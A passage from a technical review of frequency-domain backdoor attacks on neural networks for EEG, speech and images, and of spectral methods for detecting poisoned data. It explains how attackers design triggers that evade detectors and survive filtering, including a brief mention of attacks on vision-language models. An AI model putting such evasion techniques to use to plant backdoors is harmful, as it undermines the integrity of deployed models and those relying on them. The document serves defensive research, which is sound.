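With proper anti-aliasing, reducing the sampling rate to 25% of the original would act much like the filter that removes everything above 30 Hz. That filter defeated the unscattered trigger on emotion and motor imagery, yet after down-sampling the trigger succeeded at rates of 0.807 and 0.990, respectively. A reduction by 25% therefore fits these results better, unless the high frequencies survived through aliasing. It would also be a mild test, because the emotion recordings had already lost most activity above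 50 Hz and lowering their Nyquist frequency to 75 Hz would remove almost nothing.

Huang and colleagues report no filtering or resampling test for FreqBack. Its triggers target the frequencies each model is sensitive to, so a low-pass filter would probably weaken a trigger fitted to a CNN more than one fitted to a recurrent network.

### Filtering GDBack's speech trigger

Xiong and colleagues tested their speech attack under four kinds of preprocessing. The large drops in clean accuracy suggest that they preprocessed only the test data and trained the models on unprocessed speech. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

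| Preprocessing | ECAPA-TDNN | x-vector | RawNet3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 99% / 95% |
| Resampling to 8 kHz | 10% / 92% | 10% / 78% | 56% / 97% |
| Low-pass filter at 3.4 kHz | 14% / 99% | 13% / 97% | 94% / 98% |
| Random phase jitter | 99% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 99% / 95% |
| Random all-pass filter | 99% / 100% | 100% / 99% | 98% / 93% |

The high success rates on ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector after the first two operations are hard to interpret because these models also misidentified most clean speech, and Xiong and colleagues do not report how often the models named the target speaker when no trigger was present. The RawNet3 result is clearer because that model still correctly identified 94% of the low-pass-filtered clean recordings. It could have mistaken at most about 6% for the target speaker, so the trigger must account for most of the 98% success rate.

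That result is surprising because the trigger is centred at 4,000 Hz, above the filter's cutoff. An ideal filter would leave only frequencies that the trigger delays by 2 milliseconds or less. The real filter may have cut off gradually, which would weaken the sound near 4,000 Hz without changing how much the trigger delays it. The model might then still detect the delay. Xiong and colleagues do not give the filter's steepness, so this is a guess.

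Resampling to 8 kHz puts the new Nyquist frequency at 4 kHz, exactly the trigger's centre. Frequencies just below that could survive and keep most of their delay, which is still 7.7 milliseconds at 3,800 Hz.

### Noise, rooms and loudspeakers

Xiong and colleagues also added simulated reverberation and background sound to speech for ECAPA-TDNN. They measured reverberation by how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the background sound, and at 5 decibels about three times.

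| Condition | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99% | 100% |
| Reverberation, 0.2 s | 83% | 96% |
| Reverberation, 0.5 s | 55% | 90% |
| Reverberation, 0.8 s | 40% | 82% |
| Noise, 20 dB / 5 dB | 82% / 46% | 99% / 98% |
| Other speech, 20 dB / 5 dB | 88% / 49% | 99% / 88% |
| Music, 20 dB / 5 dB | 79% / 29% | 100% / 97% |

Under mild distortion, clean accuracy is high enough to show that the trigger causes most of the target predictions. Under the strongest distortion, the model misidentifies most clean speech, so the trigger's effect is harder to判断 without knowing how often the model assigns the target label to distorted speech that has no trigger.

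In a physical test, 200 triggered recordings per model were played through a smartphone and recorded with a computer one metre away in an ordinary room. The success rate fell from 100% to 96.5% on ECAPA-TDNN and from 96% to 78% on RawNet3. On x-vector it rose from 98.5% to 99%, a difference of one recording.

The loudspeaker, room and microphone add their own delays, but enough of the trigger's delay evidently survived for the models to recognise it. Xiong and colleagues did not report results for clean speech played through the same equipment, so the playback itself could have caused some of the target predictions. The attacker added the trigger digitally before playing the speech, so the experiment covers playing a prepared recording to the system but not altering another person's live voice.

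### Ultrasonic triggers

Ultrasound is an extreme case of hiding a trigger at high frequencies. Xiong and colleagues cite *Can You Hear It?*, a 2022 paper by Koffas and others that used inaudible ultrasonic signals to attack speech recognition. Such a trigger works only if the equipment and preprocessing preserve frequencies above about 20 kHz.

A recording must have a sampling rate above 42 kHz to represent a 21 kHz tone without aliasing. If the victim then resamples to 16 kHz, the rate in the GDBack experiments, a proper anti-aliasing filter removes the tone. Without that filter, the tone reappears at 5 kHz, where people can hear it. An ultrasonic trigger can therefore work well against a system that keeps the full bandwidth but fail against one that uses 16 kHz speech.

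### The conflict between hiding and surviving

Professor X's reward also has to balance spreading the trigger's frequencies apart with keeping them high. Widening the smallest gap between frequencies by one position adds as much to the reward as raising the lowest frequency by 60 positions, so the reward favors scattering the trigger far more than keeping it high.

Suppose the attack uses ten whole-number frequencies from 0 to 100 Hz. If all ten are above 30 Hz, the smallest gap between them is at most 7 Hz. Spreading them over the whole range allows a smallest gap of 11 Hz, but the lowest frequency must then be 0 or 1 Hz. The wider spread raises the reward by about 1.0, as much as an extra 51 percentage points of attack success would. It also puts three of the ten frequencies below 30 Hz.

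A spectral trigger may still work if only a few of its frequencies survive filtering. When Liu and colleagues cut the share of altered frequencies from 10% to 5%, attack success fell only from 0.813 to 0.744 on the emotion data and from 0.944 to 0.923 on the epilepsy data. But amplitude mixing tends to be more visible at low frequencies, where EEG is usually strongest. Liu and colleagues do not measure the trade-off between the scattered trigger's visibility and its ability to survive filtering.

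Image attacks must also account for filters. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes a method that first selects frequencies robust to filtering.

A low-pass filter is a defence that does little harm to clean accuracy when the task does not need the frequencies it removes. On motor imagery, removing everything above 30 Hz stopped the unscattered trigger without lowering clean accuracy. On emotion, the same filter lowered clean accuracy by four points with the unscattered trigger and by seven with the scattered one, which it failed to stop. An attacker who places part of the trigger in the band the model needs makes the trigger somewhat less hidden, but the victim then cannot filter it out without also discarding useful signal.

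## How did the contest over frequency triggers unfold for images?

Researchers who attack image classifiers faced the same conflict between hiding a trigger and making it survive filtering. A detector introduced in 2021 looks for triggers in an image's spectrum. Later attackers designed triggers to evade this kind of inspection, to survive filtering and compression, or both.

### Artifacts that people overlook

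Attackers had mostly designed image triggers as patterns of pixels and relied on people not noticing them. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) examined eight of these triggers with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), a relative of the DFT that uses only cosines. An image has frequencies in two directions, across and down. Low frequencies describe gradual changes in brightness or colour, and high ones describe fine texture and sharp edges.

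In photographs, the average spectrum falls roughly as 1/*f*², so doubling the frequency divides it by about four. All eight triggers added energy at high frequencies, where clean photographs have little. A small sticker does this because, like a single spike in a time series, it spreads energy across the whole spectrum. Triggers made by a generative network do it because such networks enlarge small internal images, which leaves high-frequency traces.

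The explanation is less convincing for Blend, an attack that mixes a faint cartoon into a photograph. The extra energy in its artifacts more likely comes from the cartoon's sharp outlines. Zeng and colleagues attribute the artifacts to combining two unrelated images, but the DCT is linear, so a weighted average of two images can't be stronger at any frequency than the stronger of the two.

To detect triggers, a classifier was trained to tell the spectra of clean images from those of altered ones. A defender doesn't know the attacker's trigger, so the altered images contained substitutes, which were white rectangles, coloured rectangles, noise, shadows or faint copies of other images. For 32 × 32 pixel images, the detector was a network with six convolutional layers. For 224 × 224 pixel faces, a linear classifier was enough.

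The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average. Zeng and colleagues do not list the false alarm rate separately, but it can be calculated from the detector's accuracy because half of each test set was clean.

| Dataset | Triggered images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) | 98.0% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 98.1% | 12% |
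| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 99.5% | 1.4% |

The PubFig false-alarm rate comes from five of the six triggers tested on that dataset. The results for the sixth imply a rate of 12%. A detector trained on the pixels of CIFAR-10 images caught only 26% of the triggered images, so the frequency transform makes a large difference.

False alarms matter more when triggers are rare. If 50 of 1,000 road signs carried triggers, the detector would catch about 49 of them but also flag about 115 clean signs. Someone cleaning a large training set might accept losing those clean signs, but the false alarms would be much harder to accept in a car that has to read every sign it passes.

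The detector also needs clean images similar to those it will inspect. This table gives results on road signs for detectors with different training data:

| Training data | Watermark trigger caught | Blend caught | Clean signs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 100% | 99% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then 200 road-sign images | 100% | 46% | 17% |

Adding 200 images (100 clean signs and 100 altered copies) removed most of the false alarms, but the detector then missed over half of the Blend images.

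### A smooth trigger and a retrained detector

Zeng and colleagues then designed a trigger to evade their own detector. Simple patterns passed through a low-pass filter worked poorly as triggers. On CIFAR-10, they averaged 76% success and reduced clean accuracy to 76%, from 86% without poisoning.

Their better method starts with a normally trained classifier and an empty trigger. For each image, it calculates a small change that would move the classifier's prediction towards the target class, smooths that change with a low-pass filter, and adds it to the trigger. It repeats this until the trigger fools the classifier often enough. The algorithm also chooses the target class, picking the wrong class that the trigger produces most often.

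With 10% poisoning, the smooth trigger succeeded 97% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% on GTSRB. Clean accuracy fell by at most one point. The original detector caught only 55% of the triggered road signs.

The search looks for a trigger that fools a clean classifier, so some of this success might not require poisoning. However, the attack's success rate reached about 95% within the first pass through the poisoned training data, when the new model's training accuracy was still below 30%. This suggests that the model learned the trigger quickly rather than merely sharing a weakness with the original classifier.

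The defender responded by retraining the detector. Training on an ordinary filtered pattern taught it to recognise that pattern but not others. After training on the optimised smooth trigger, it caught 89% of filtered triggers it had not seen, and its detection rate for the smooth trigger on road signs rose from 55% to 86%. Rejecting the inputs it flagged reduced the attack's success to 20% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on GTSRB.

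In this test, the defender had the attacker's exact trigger. The 89% figure is a fairer measure of how well the detector handles new triggers, but those triggers were weaker than the one it trained on. An attacker could also optimise another trigger against the retrained detector, but Zeng and colleagues did not try this.

### FTrojan's two chosen frequencies

*An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) describes FTrojan, which puts the trigger directly into the spectrum. The attacker separates an image into one brightness channel and two colour channels, and puts the trigger in the colour channels because people are less sensitive to small changes in colour than in brightness. They divide these channels into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels and add a fixed amount to two DCT coefficients in each block, one at a middle frequency and one at the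 highest. After the inverse transform, the trigger is a faint fixed pattern that the attacker can add to any image.

With 5% of the training data poisoned, FTrojan succeeded at least 99% of the time on five datasets and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points. The trigger's high-frequency component is harder to see, and its middle-frequency component is more likely to survive a filter.

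Triggers at low frequencies worked less well. *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that the attack on road signs succeeded 45% of the time with a trigger at one low frequency and 99% of the time with one near the top of the spectrum. Photographs are already strong at low frequencies, so a change of the same size is probably harder for a model to learn there.

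In the earlier version, Wang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary outlier detection could find the trigger. They ranked training images by how unusual their DCT spectra looked. Poisoned images made up 5% of the whole set and only 5% to 6% of the highest-ranked images, so the ranking did about as well as random selection.

This is weak evidence that FTrojan would evade Zeng and colleagues' detector, which is trained on examples of altered images. Outlier detection also examines each image separately, although FTrojan adds the same pattern to every image. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) averaged the spectra of 10,000 images with FTrojan's trigger and found two clear spikes.

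A defender who doesn't know which images carry the trigger could still average each class separately. If an attacker adds the trigger to 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and relabels them as one class, about a third of that class carries the trigger. The class's average coefficient at the trigger's frequency would shift by about a third of the amount the attacker added to each image.

Filtering was more effective than outlier detection. When Wang and colleagues filtered the training images, FTrojan's success on road signs fell from 99% to between 3% and 11%, and clean accuracy dropped by four to eight points. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success fell to between 6% and 26%, but some filters lowered clean accuracy by up to 34 points. They see this as a "fundamental accuracy-robustness trade-off", but the loss of accuracy depends heavily on the filter. BM3D, a denoiser that combines similar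 patches of an image, cut success on CIFAR-10 to 16% and lowered accuracy by only five points.

### Mixing low frequencies and choosing sensitive ones

FIBA (Feng and colleagues, 2022) mixes the low-frequency amplitudes of a trigger image into other images and keeps those images' original phases. Professor X later adapted this method for EEG. JPEG compression removes fine detail before broad patterns, so a low-frequency trigger is more likely to survive it.

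Hammoud and Ghanem used a heatmap to find the frequencies a model is most sensitive to. They overwrote those DFT coefficients with fixed values, whereas FTrojan adds to the existing values. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 88% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

Their ablation supports the use of heatmaps more strongly than FreqBack's does. On ImageNet with 1% poisoning, a trigger at the most sensitive frequencies achieved 88% success, compared with 54% and 57% for two random choices of frequencies, although all three triggers were about equally visible. FreqBack gained less than one point from its heatmap, but half of its training data carried a trigger. Choosing sensitive frequencies may help most when few training samples are poisoned.

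An attacker can use a heatmap from a different architecture than the victim's. Hammoud and Ghanem attacked one network on CIFAR-10 with frequencies and values chosen for three others. With 0.4% poisoning, the attacks succeeded 94% to 95% of the time, compared with 85% in the main experiment, which used the network's own heatmap. The triggers may have differed in size, so this does not show that frequencies chosen for another network work better. Before poisoning, the same triggers produced the target class only 2% to 6% of the time, so nearly all of their success came from the backdoor.

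Hammoud and Ghanem also tested two defences that alter an image's spectrum, JPEG compression and an autoencoder (a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it). Either could almost completely disable their attack on CIFAR-10.

Attackers responded by including compressed or reconstructed copies of the triggered images in training, so that the model also learned the altered trigger. The attack success rate then stayed above 80% even when compression had reduced clean accuracy by ten points. Neither defence reliably stopped FIBA, which uses a low-frequency trigger.

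### LFBA's search for a trigger that survives

Qiao and colleagues designed the LFBA attack to resist filtering as FIBA does while changing the image less. The attack searches for three frequencies in the lowest 18% of the DCT spectrum and the amount to add to each. The search favours triggers that a substitute model learns well and penalises large changes.

Qiao and colleagues call their search simulated annealing, but their published algorithm is in practice a random search. It draws a new random trigger in each round and keeps the best one so far. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse solution to avoid getting stuck, and does so less often as a "temperature" falls. In the published algorithm, the temperature only determines how many rounds it runs.

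Even when restricted to low frequencies, the search found triggers with over 99% success on five datasets at 5% poisoning. Qiao and colleagues then filtered or compressed CIFAR-10 test images without retraining the model. The middle columns give attack success, and "full spectrum" is the same search without the low-frequency restriction.

| Processing | FTrojan | LFBA | LFBA, full spectrum | Clean accuracy with LFBA |
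|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 6% | 99% | 8% | 72% |
| Wiener filter, 3 × 3 | 11% | 98% | 7% | 72% |
| BM3D, weakest setting | 16% | 99% | 14% | 88% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 9% | 90% | 10% | 83% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 9% | 76% | 9% | 76% |

The most useful comparison is between LFBA's two versions, because they differ only in which frequencies the trigger can use. Across eight settings, the low-frequency trigger averaged 94% success and the full-spectrum trigger averaged 9%.

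FTrojan's figures may not be directly comparable. Its two success rates after BM3D, 15.84% and 19.33%, match those Wang and colleagues obtained by filtering the data before training. Qiao and colleagues say they filtered test images, so they may have reused results from a different experiment.

A trigger that survives filtering may still be detectable. Qiao and colleagues conclude that frequency inspection is "ineffective" against LFBA because the average spectra of triggered and clean images look alike. They don't report a detection rate for a trained classifier, which might detect differences that aren't visible in a plot.

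### Very few poisoned images

*WPDA* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) aims to poison so few images that they are hard to find. It uses wavelet packets, which divide an image into frequency bands and then divide those bands again. Unlike a DCT of the whole image, this decomposition keeps some information about where each detail occurs.

For CIFAR-10, two rounds of division produce 16 frequency bands in four groups. The attacker excludes the lowest-frequency band, where changes are easy to see, and selects the highest-scoring band in each group. They then insert values derived from a trigger image into the selected bands.

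WPDA's score is supposed to identify bands with important information, but the formula adds positive and negative coefficients before taking the absolute value. A band with large coefficients of both signs could therefore score close to zero. Even so, WPDA succeeded 98% of the time on CIFAR-10 with two poisoned images among 50,000. On two harder datasets, it succeeded 85% and 81% of the time at the same poisoning rate, while none of the other attacks exceeded 13%.

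Two poisoned images are very hard to find by screening the training set. Even if the CIFAR-10 detector caught both, its 2.3% false-alarm rate would leave a defender to sort through about 1,150 wrongly flagged clean images. But the attacker must also add the trigger to an input when using the model, and the defender can inspect that input.

### Attacks from 2024 to 2026

DUBA, published by Gao and colleagues in 2024, is designed to hide its trigger in both the pixels and the spectrum. It inserts the trigger with a wavelet transform and then smooths it with Fourier and cosine transforms.

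*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) also tries to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the model. The attacker trains an ordinary classifier, finds the parts of a target-class image that the classifier relies on most, and keeps the DCT coefficients that barely change when the rest of the image is suppressed. The attacker then moves the matching coefficients in other images towards those values, while limiting the change to each pixel.

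They tested this attack against a detector based on the one by Zeng and colleagues:

| Attack | Road signs flagged | Animal photographs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99% |
| FIBA | 100% | 99% |
| WaNet | 6% | 4% |
| 3S | 1.5% | 1.0% |

The detector apparently also flagged 1.5% of clean road signs, so it did no better than chance against 3S there. WaNet, which slightly warps an image, was almost as hard to detect even though its designers worked with pixels. An attacker can therefore evade a spectral detector without designing the trigger in the frequency domain.

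The detector was trained on other kinds of trigger, so these results don't show whether retraining it on 3S images would help, as retraining did for the smooth trigger. Activation Clustering, a defence that looks for separate groups in a model's internal responses, still detected 3S.

The result for FIBA may depend on an unusually visible version of the attack. Image researchers often measure a trigger's size by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which converts to an RMS change as a share of the pixel range:

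$$\rho=10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}.$$

On the two datasets in the table, FIBA's PSNR was about 15 decibels, or changes of 16% to 19%. In the tests by Qiao and colleagues, its PSNR was close to 30 decibels, or changes of about 3%. That fainter version might be much harder for the detector to catch.

*Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks*, which cites articles from November 2025, describes FDPS, a method that shifts the phase of selected high-frequency components in an image's colour channels. The attacker discards any result that differs too much from the original on LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity. With 2% poisoning, the attack succeeded 99% of the time on road signs.

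The abstract overstates FDPS's advantage over four earlier attacks in attack success, clean accuracy and structural similarity. On CIFAR-10 with one network, FDPS succeeded 99.3% of the time, compared with 99.9% for Blend and 99.7% for DUBA. Its clearest advantage is in LPIPS, where it had the best score on all three datasets.

FDPS achieved its highest success rate at the position halfway along both axes of the DFT. For a real-valued image with an even width and height, the coefficient there is always real, so its phase can only be 0 or 180 degrees. If FDPS changes only that coefficient, any phase shift other than 180 degrees would produce complex pixel values, and keeping only their real part would reduce the component's amplitude.

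The abstract lists defences that examine the model or its predictions, not the image's spectrum, and proposes dedicated frequency-domain detectors as future work. FDPS might also be vulnerable to JPEG compression, because it uses high frequencies in the colour channels, which JPEG often stores in less detail.

Frequency triggers have since been used against models other than classifiers. *FreqDoor* (2026) applies them to vision-language models, which generate text about images, and describes research on such attacks as still limited.

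### Why the results don't transfer directly to sensors

The detector trained on CIFAR-10 flagged 63% of clean road signs, even though photographs have broadly similar spectra. The spectra of sensor signals differ far more, from those of slow temperature curves to the spectral lines of rotating machines. High-frequency energy that would be suspicious in a photograph may be normal in a vibration recording.

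The sampling rate is another difference. It determines how far up the spectrum mains hum appears, so a detector trained on one device could mistake ordinary interference on another for a trigger.

LFBA puts its trigger in low frequencies, which works because JPEG compression and blurring mostly remove high ones. Sensor preprocessing often removes both low and high frequencies, as the 8 to 30 Hz EEG filter does, so the equivalent strategy is to put the trigger in frequencies that the task needs.

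FTrojan and FDPS also exploit people's weak sensitivity to small colour changes. Most sensor data has no colour channel, and a measure like LPIPS, which compares images using features from a neural network, cannot show whether a neurologist would notice a change in an EEG. Speech is closer to images in this respect, because people can listen to it and rate its quality.

Other ideas did carry over, including FIBA's amplitude mixing in Professor X and heatmaps in FreqBack.

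Hammoud and Ghanem's training on compressed copies closely resembles Meng and colleagues' use of randomly delayed pulses for EEG. An attacker who expects filtering could similarly include filtered copies of poisoned recordings in the training data, but this would help only if part of the trigger survives the filter.

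## Can spectral analysis expose a trigger in sensor data?

Zeng and colleagues could build a detector for images because photographs have broadly similar spectra. Sensor signals lack this similarity, so a defender has to determine what would stand out against a particular sensor's noise. The easiest trigger to analyse is a steady tone at a fixed frequency.

### A tone in one recording

Suppose each of *N* readings contains independent noise with standard deviation *s*, and the attacker adds a cosine of amplitude *a* that falls exactly on a frequency bin. The cosine shifts that bin's coefficient by *aN*/2, so its power (the squared magnitude) is *a*²*N*²/4. The noise has an average power of *Ns*² in every bin. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore

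$$r=\frac{a^2N^2/4}{Ns^2}=\frac{a^2N}{4s^2}.$$

A tone of fixed amplitude becomes easier to find as the recording gets longer. If its amplitude is 0.2 times the standard deviation of white background noise, the tone's power in its frequency bin is 0.3 times the expected noise power for 30 readings, 3 times for 300 and 10 times for 1,000.

A ratio of 3 is not especially high, because noise power fluctuates a lot. If the noise is Gaussian, the chance that its power in a bin exceeds *η* times the average is $e^{-\eta}$. A defender who knows the trigger's frequency and accepts false alarms on 1% of clean series can flag any power above 4.6 times the average. If the frequency is unknown, the defender has to check every bin, and with 150 bins the same threshold would flag 78% of clean series. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1% would then require a threshold of ln(150/0.01), or 9.6, times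 the average.

| Readings | *r* | Bins | Tone caught, frequency known | Tone caught, all bins checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 15 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 3 | 150 | 35% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 94% | 47% |

A monitor in continuous use needs an even stricter threshold. If it checks one 300-reading window per second, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 36 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one a day would require a threshold of about 16.

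### Pooling many recordings

Someone who holds the training data can average the power in each bin over *M* series. The noise power in a bin has a standard deviation equal to its mean, so averaging reduces the random error to 1/√*M* of the mean. If a share *p* of the series carries the tone, the average rises by *pr* times the noise level. In standard errors, the shift is

$$z=p\,r\sqrt{M}.$$

With 5% poisoning, *r* = 3 and 1,000 series, *z* is 4.7. Checking 150 bins raises the threshold from 2.3 to 3.8 standard errors, which is still below 4.7, so the pooled test would usually find a tone that the single-series test catches 4% of the time.

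Sorting the series by label helps further. Suppose the 1,000 series fall into ten equal classes, and the attacker picks one as the target and relabels 50 series from the other nine as that class. The target class now has 150 series, a third of them poisoned, and the shift within it is 12 standard errors.

Many real training sets are too small for the unsorted test. The table applies the formula to four of the datasets that Huang and colleagues used for FreqBack. It assumes white noise, a single channel, and a tone of 0.2 standard deviations in 5% of the training series.

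| Dataset | Readings per series | Training series | Shift (standard errors) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartwatch movements | 30 | 242 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Epilepsy movements | 206 | 220 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Gestures | 315 | 352 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Household devices | 96 | 8,926 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Only the household data passes. FreqBack's experiments use a 50% share of backdoor data, which would make each shift ten times larger, but FreqBack's attacker trains the model and never shares the poisoned series.

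### Why real sensor noise weakens the test

For coloured noise, whose power varies with frequency, the defender must replace *Ns*² with the noise power at the tone's frequency. The 12 Hz ripple from the opening example has an *r* of 0.125 in white noise. This rises to 12.5 if the signal has a hundredth of the white noise's power near 12 Hz. With ten times the white noise's power there, *r* falls to 0.0125 and the ripple is practically impossible to find.

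The noise level also varies between recordings. If its standard deviation across series is *c* times its mean, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+2c^2}$. With *c* = 1, the shift falls from 4.7 to 2.7, below the threshold. A tone halfway between two bins puts only about 41% of its power in each, which by itself reduces the shift from 4.7 to 1.9.

The formula also treats all *M* series as independent. One-second windows from the same person share that person's typical spectrum, so 1,000 windows from 15 people give much less information about natural variation than 1,000 windows from 1,000 people would.

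Even a clear peak may have a harmless source. Mains hum and rotating machinery both produce narrow spectral lines, and a power test cannot distinguish them from a trigger.

### How much clean data does a defender need?

The pooled test assumes the defender knows the normal noise level. This matters because the tone in the main example raises average power by only 15%. A sensor with 7% more gain at that frequency would cause nearly the same rise.

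A trusted set of clean recordings can supply the normal level, but the estimate has its own error. With $M_0$ clean series, the shift becomes

$$z=\frac{p\,r}{\sqrt{1/M+1/M_0}}.$$

The shift of 4.7 drops to 1.4 with 100 clean series and to 3.4 with 1,000, both below the 3.8 threshold. To check 1,000 suspect series, the defender would need about 1,800 clean ones from similar sensors, people and tasks. A defender with that much trusted data might prefer to train on it and discard the suspect series.

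A defender without clean data has to find a comparison inside the suspect data:

- Neighbouring bins give a local noise level if the natural spectrum is smooth. They can reveal a narrow tone but not a trigger spread over a wide band.
- Other classes can serve as a reference, but a spectral difference between classes may be exactly what the model is meant to learn.
- Recordings from other contributors can reveal a source with an odd spectrum. In the Professor X experiments, all the poisoned EEG came from one person, so a defender could mistake the trigger for that person's normal brain activity.

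### Weak tones and phase

If a tone always has the same phase, the defender can average the complex coefficients instead of their power, which tends to cancel the noise but not the tone. The ratio of the tone's power to the remaining noise power in that average is *p*²*rM*.

In the main example, averaging coefficients gives a shift of 7.5, below the threshold of 9.6, so averaging power works better. Averaging coefficients is better for weaker tones. With *r* = 0.3, 5% poisoning and 10,000 series of 30 readings, it gives a shift of 7.5 against a threshold of 7.3, while averaging power gives 1.5 against a threshold of 3.2. The chance of detecting the trigger by averaging coefficients is then about even.

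An attacker can defeat the phase test by varying when the trigger starts. Meng and colleagues randomly delayed their EEG pulses by up to 80% of a period. With those delays, averaging the coefficients would keep about 23% of the amplitude at the pulse train's lowest frequency and 5% of its power. The delays would not affect the power test or a test of relative phases. The phase at 10 Hz minus twice the phase at 5 Hz stays the same however late the pulses start.

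### FreqBack's triggers vary, but perhaps not completely

FreqBack optimises a new trigger for each series, so a defender cannot count on finding the same tone in every series. But its objective pushes every trigger towards the same heatmap. The heatmap contains only real numbers, which favours cosines that start at a peak or a trough. The triggers may therefore be partly alike in amplitude and phase, although the objective's term for the target class can make them differ.

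Huang and colleagues' plots for two models on the gesture data support part of this, because the triggers' average spectrum resembles the heatmap. The plots show absolute values, so they don't show phase.

This suggests that someone who receives a finished model could check for a trigger by computing the heatmap from clean labelled data and then looking for inputs with unusual power at the sensitive frequencies. The check would work badly if the model is sensitive to the same frequencies that vary most between normal recordings, which is plausible because the model relies on informative frequencies.

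Huang and colleagues do not report testing FreqBack against a dedicated spectrum-based detector. The three defences they test (fine-pruning, Neural Cleanse and feature shift tuning) all examine or alter the model.

### Borrowed amplitudes barely change the average

Professor X poisons an EEG segment by replacing four-fifths of its amplitude at a given frequency with the amplitude from a real recording. If the natural coefficients are Gaussian and the borrowed amplitude equals the average natural amplitude, poisoned segments have about 21% less power at that frequency on average. With 5% of 1,000 segments poisoned, the average power across all of them shifts by 0.3 standard errors, far too little to detect. An unusually large or small borrowed amplitude would be easier to find.

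The spread of the amplitudes is a better clue, because mixing shrinks the differences between poisoned segments to a fifth of their natural size. On the emotion data, the default settings alter half of the 62 electrodes and a tenth of roughly 100 distinct frequencies, or about 310 amplitudes per segment. A defender could search for groups of segments whose amplitudes match too closely at many of the same positions. Segments from one person are naturally similar, though, so the defender would need to compare them with other people's recordings.

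A defender could also predict each electrode's amplitude from its neighbours and look for errors that recur at the same frequencies. This could expose the trigger because nearby electrodes pick up overlapping brain activity and the attack alters only some of them. Phase differences between electrodes would not expose the trigger, because the attack preserves every phase.

A time-frequency analysis, which tracks how the spectrum changes over time, might find the edges of the altered segments. Altering a one-second segment adds or removes steady oscillations that start and stop exactly at its boundaries, which could leave small jumps once a second in a continuous recording. These jumps would not be visible in a dataset of separate, shuffled segments.

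Liu and colleagues use a t-SNE plot, which places similar samples close together, to argue that pulse triggers distort the EEG spectrum while the trigger in their own attack, Professor X, keeps it realistic. Such a plot does not measure detection or false-alarm rates. The backdoor defences they tested were Neural Cleanse, STRIP, fine-pruning and Spectral Signature. None of these examines the input's spectrum, so Professor X's resistance to a dedicated spectral detector is also untested.

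### Phase changes that leave the power spectrum alone

A power test cannot find an ideal phase-only trigger, however many recordings the defender has. The choice of phase test depends on how the attacker changes the phase.

PhaseBack gives poisoned recordings the same phase at chosen frequencies. A defender can look for this shared phase by discarding the amplitudes and averaging the phases as arrows of length 1. Natural phases point in all directions and mostly cancel. The evidence for a shared phase is *p*²*M*, where *p* is the poisoned fraction and *M* is the number of recordings, and the thresholds are the same as before. With 5% poisoning and 1,000 recordings, this is only 2.5. In a class of 150 recordings with a third poisoned, it is 17, well above the threshold of 9.6 for 150 bins.

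GDBack would pass this test, because it shifts each recording's own phase and the shifted phases still point in all directions.

The filter's delay could still reveal the trigger. A sharp sound such as a click normally starts at all frequencies at once, but in triggered speech the part near 4,000 Hz arrives about 12 milliseconds late. A defender could measure the lag between frequency bands at the start of many such sounds. Echoes and recording equipment also delay some frequencies more than others, so this check too needs a reference for normal speech.

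Xiong and colleagues compared spectrograms of one utterance by eye and found that the GDBack version looked close to the clean one. This is a weak test because a 12-millisecond shift would be hard to see in a plot of several seconds but could be measurable over hundreds of recordings.

If the data has several channels, a defender can also compare them. If the attacker filters one axis of an accelerometer, its phase relative to the other axes shifts by the same amount in every triggered recording. In a mixture of clean and triggered recordings, this shift reduces the coherence between that axis and the others, which measures how consistent their relation is at each frequency. Filtering all the axes identically would leave the relative phase and the coherence unchanged.

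| Check | Can find | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Average power | A fixed tone; regular pulses | All-pass filtering; typical borrowed amplitudes |
| Average phase | A fixed tone; a copied phase | Random start times; all-pass filtering |
| Spread of amplitudes | Borrowed amplitudes | Phase-only triggers |
| Relations between channels | Triggers that alter channels differently | The same filter on every channel |
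| Delay between frequency bands | All-pass filtering | A steady tone; borrowed amplitudes |

These entries follow from how the triggers work. They are not measured detection rates.

### SafeTime looks for repetition in time

Researchers have tested detectors on poisoned forecasting data, but the two best-documented methods look for patterns that repeat over time, not for spectral changes. SafeTime, by Obioma and colleagues, searches for the false future values that the attacker plants after each trigger.

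If a forecaster minimises squared error, its best forecast is the average future given the history *X*. For triggered histories, let $Y_0$ be the natural future and Δ the change the attacker makes to it. The trained forecast $f^*$ then satisfies

$$f^*(X)-\mathbb{E}[Y_0\mid X]=\mathbb{E}[\Delta\mid X].$$

The attacker can vary the individual changes, but their average given the history must be nonzero for the model to learn a backdoor. Each poisoned event that strengthens the backdoor therefore also gives the defender more evidence.

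SafeTime needs no clean data. It works in five steps:

1. Find moments when one or more channels move unusually for that time of day.
2. Compare the shapes at those moments with shapes at the same time on other, randomly chosen days.
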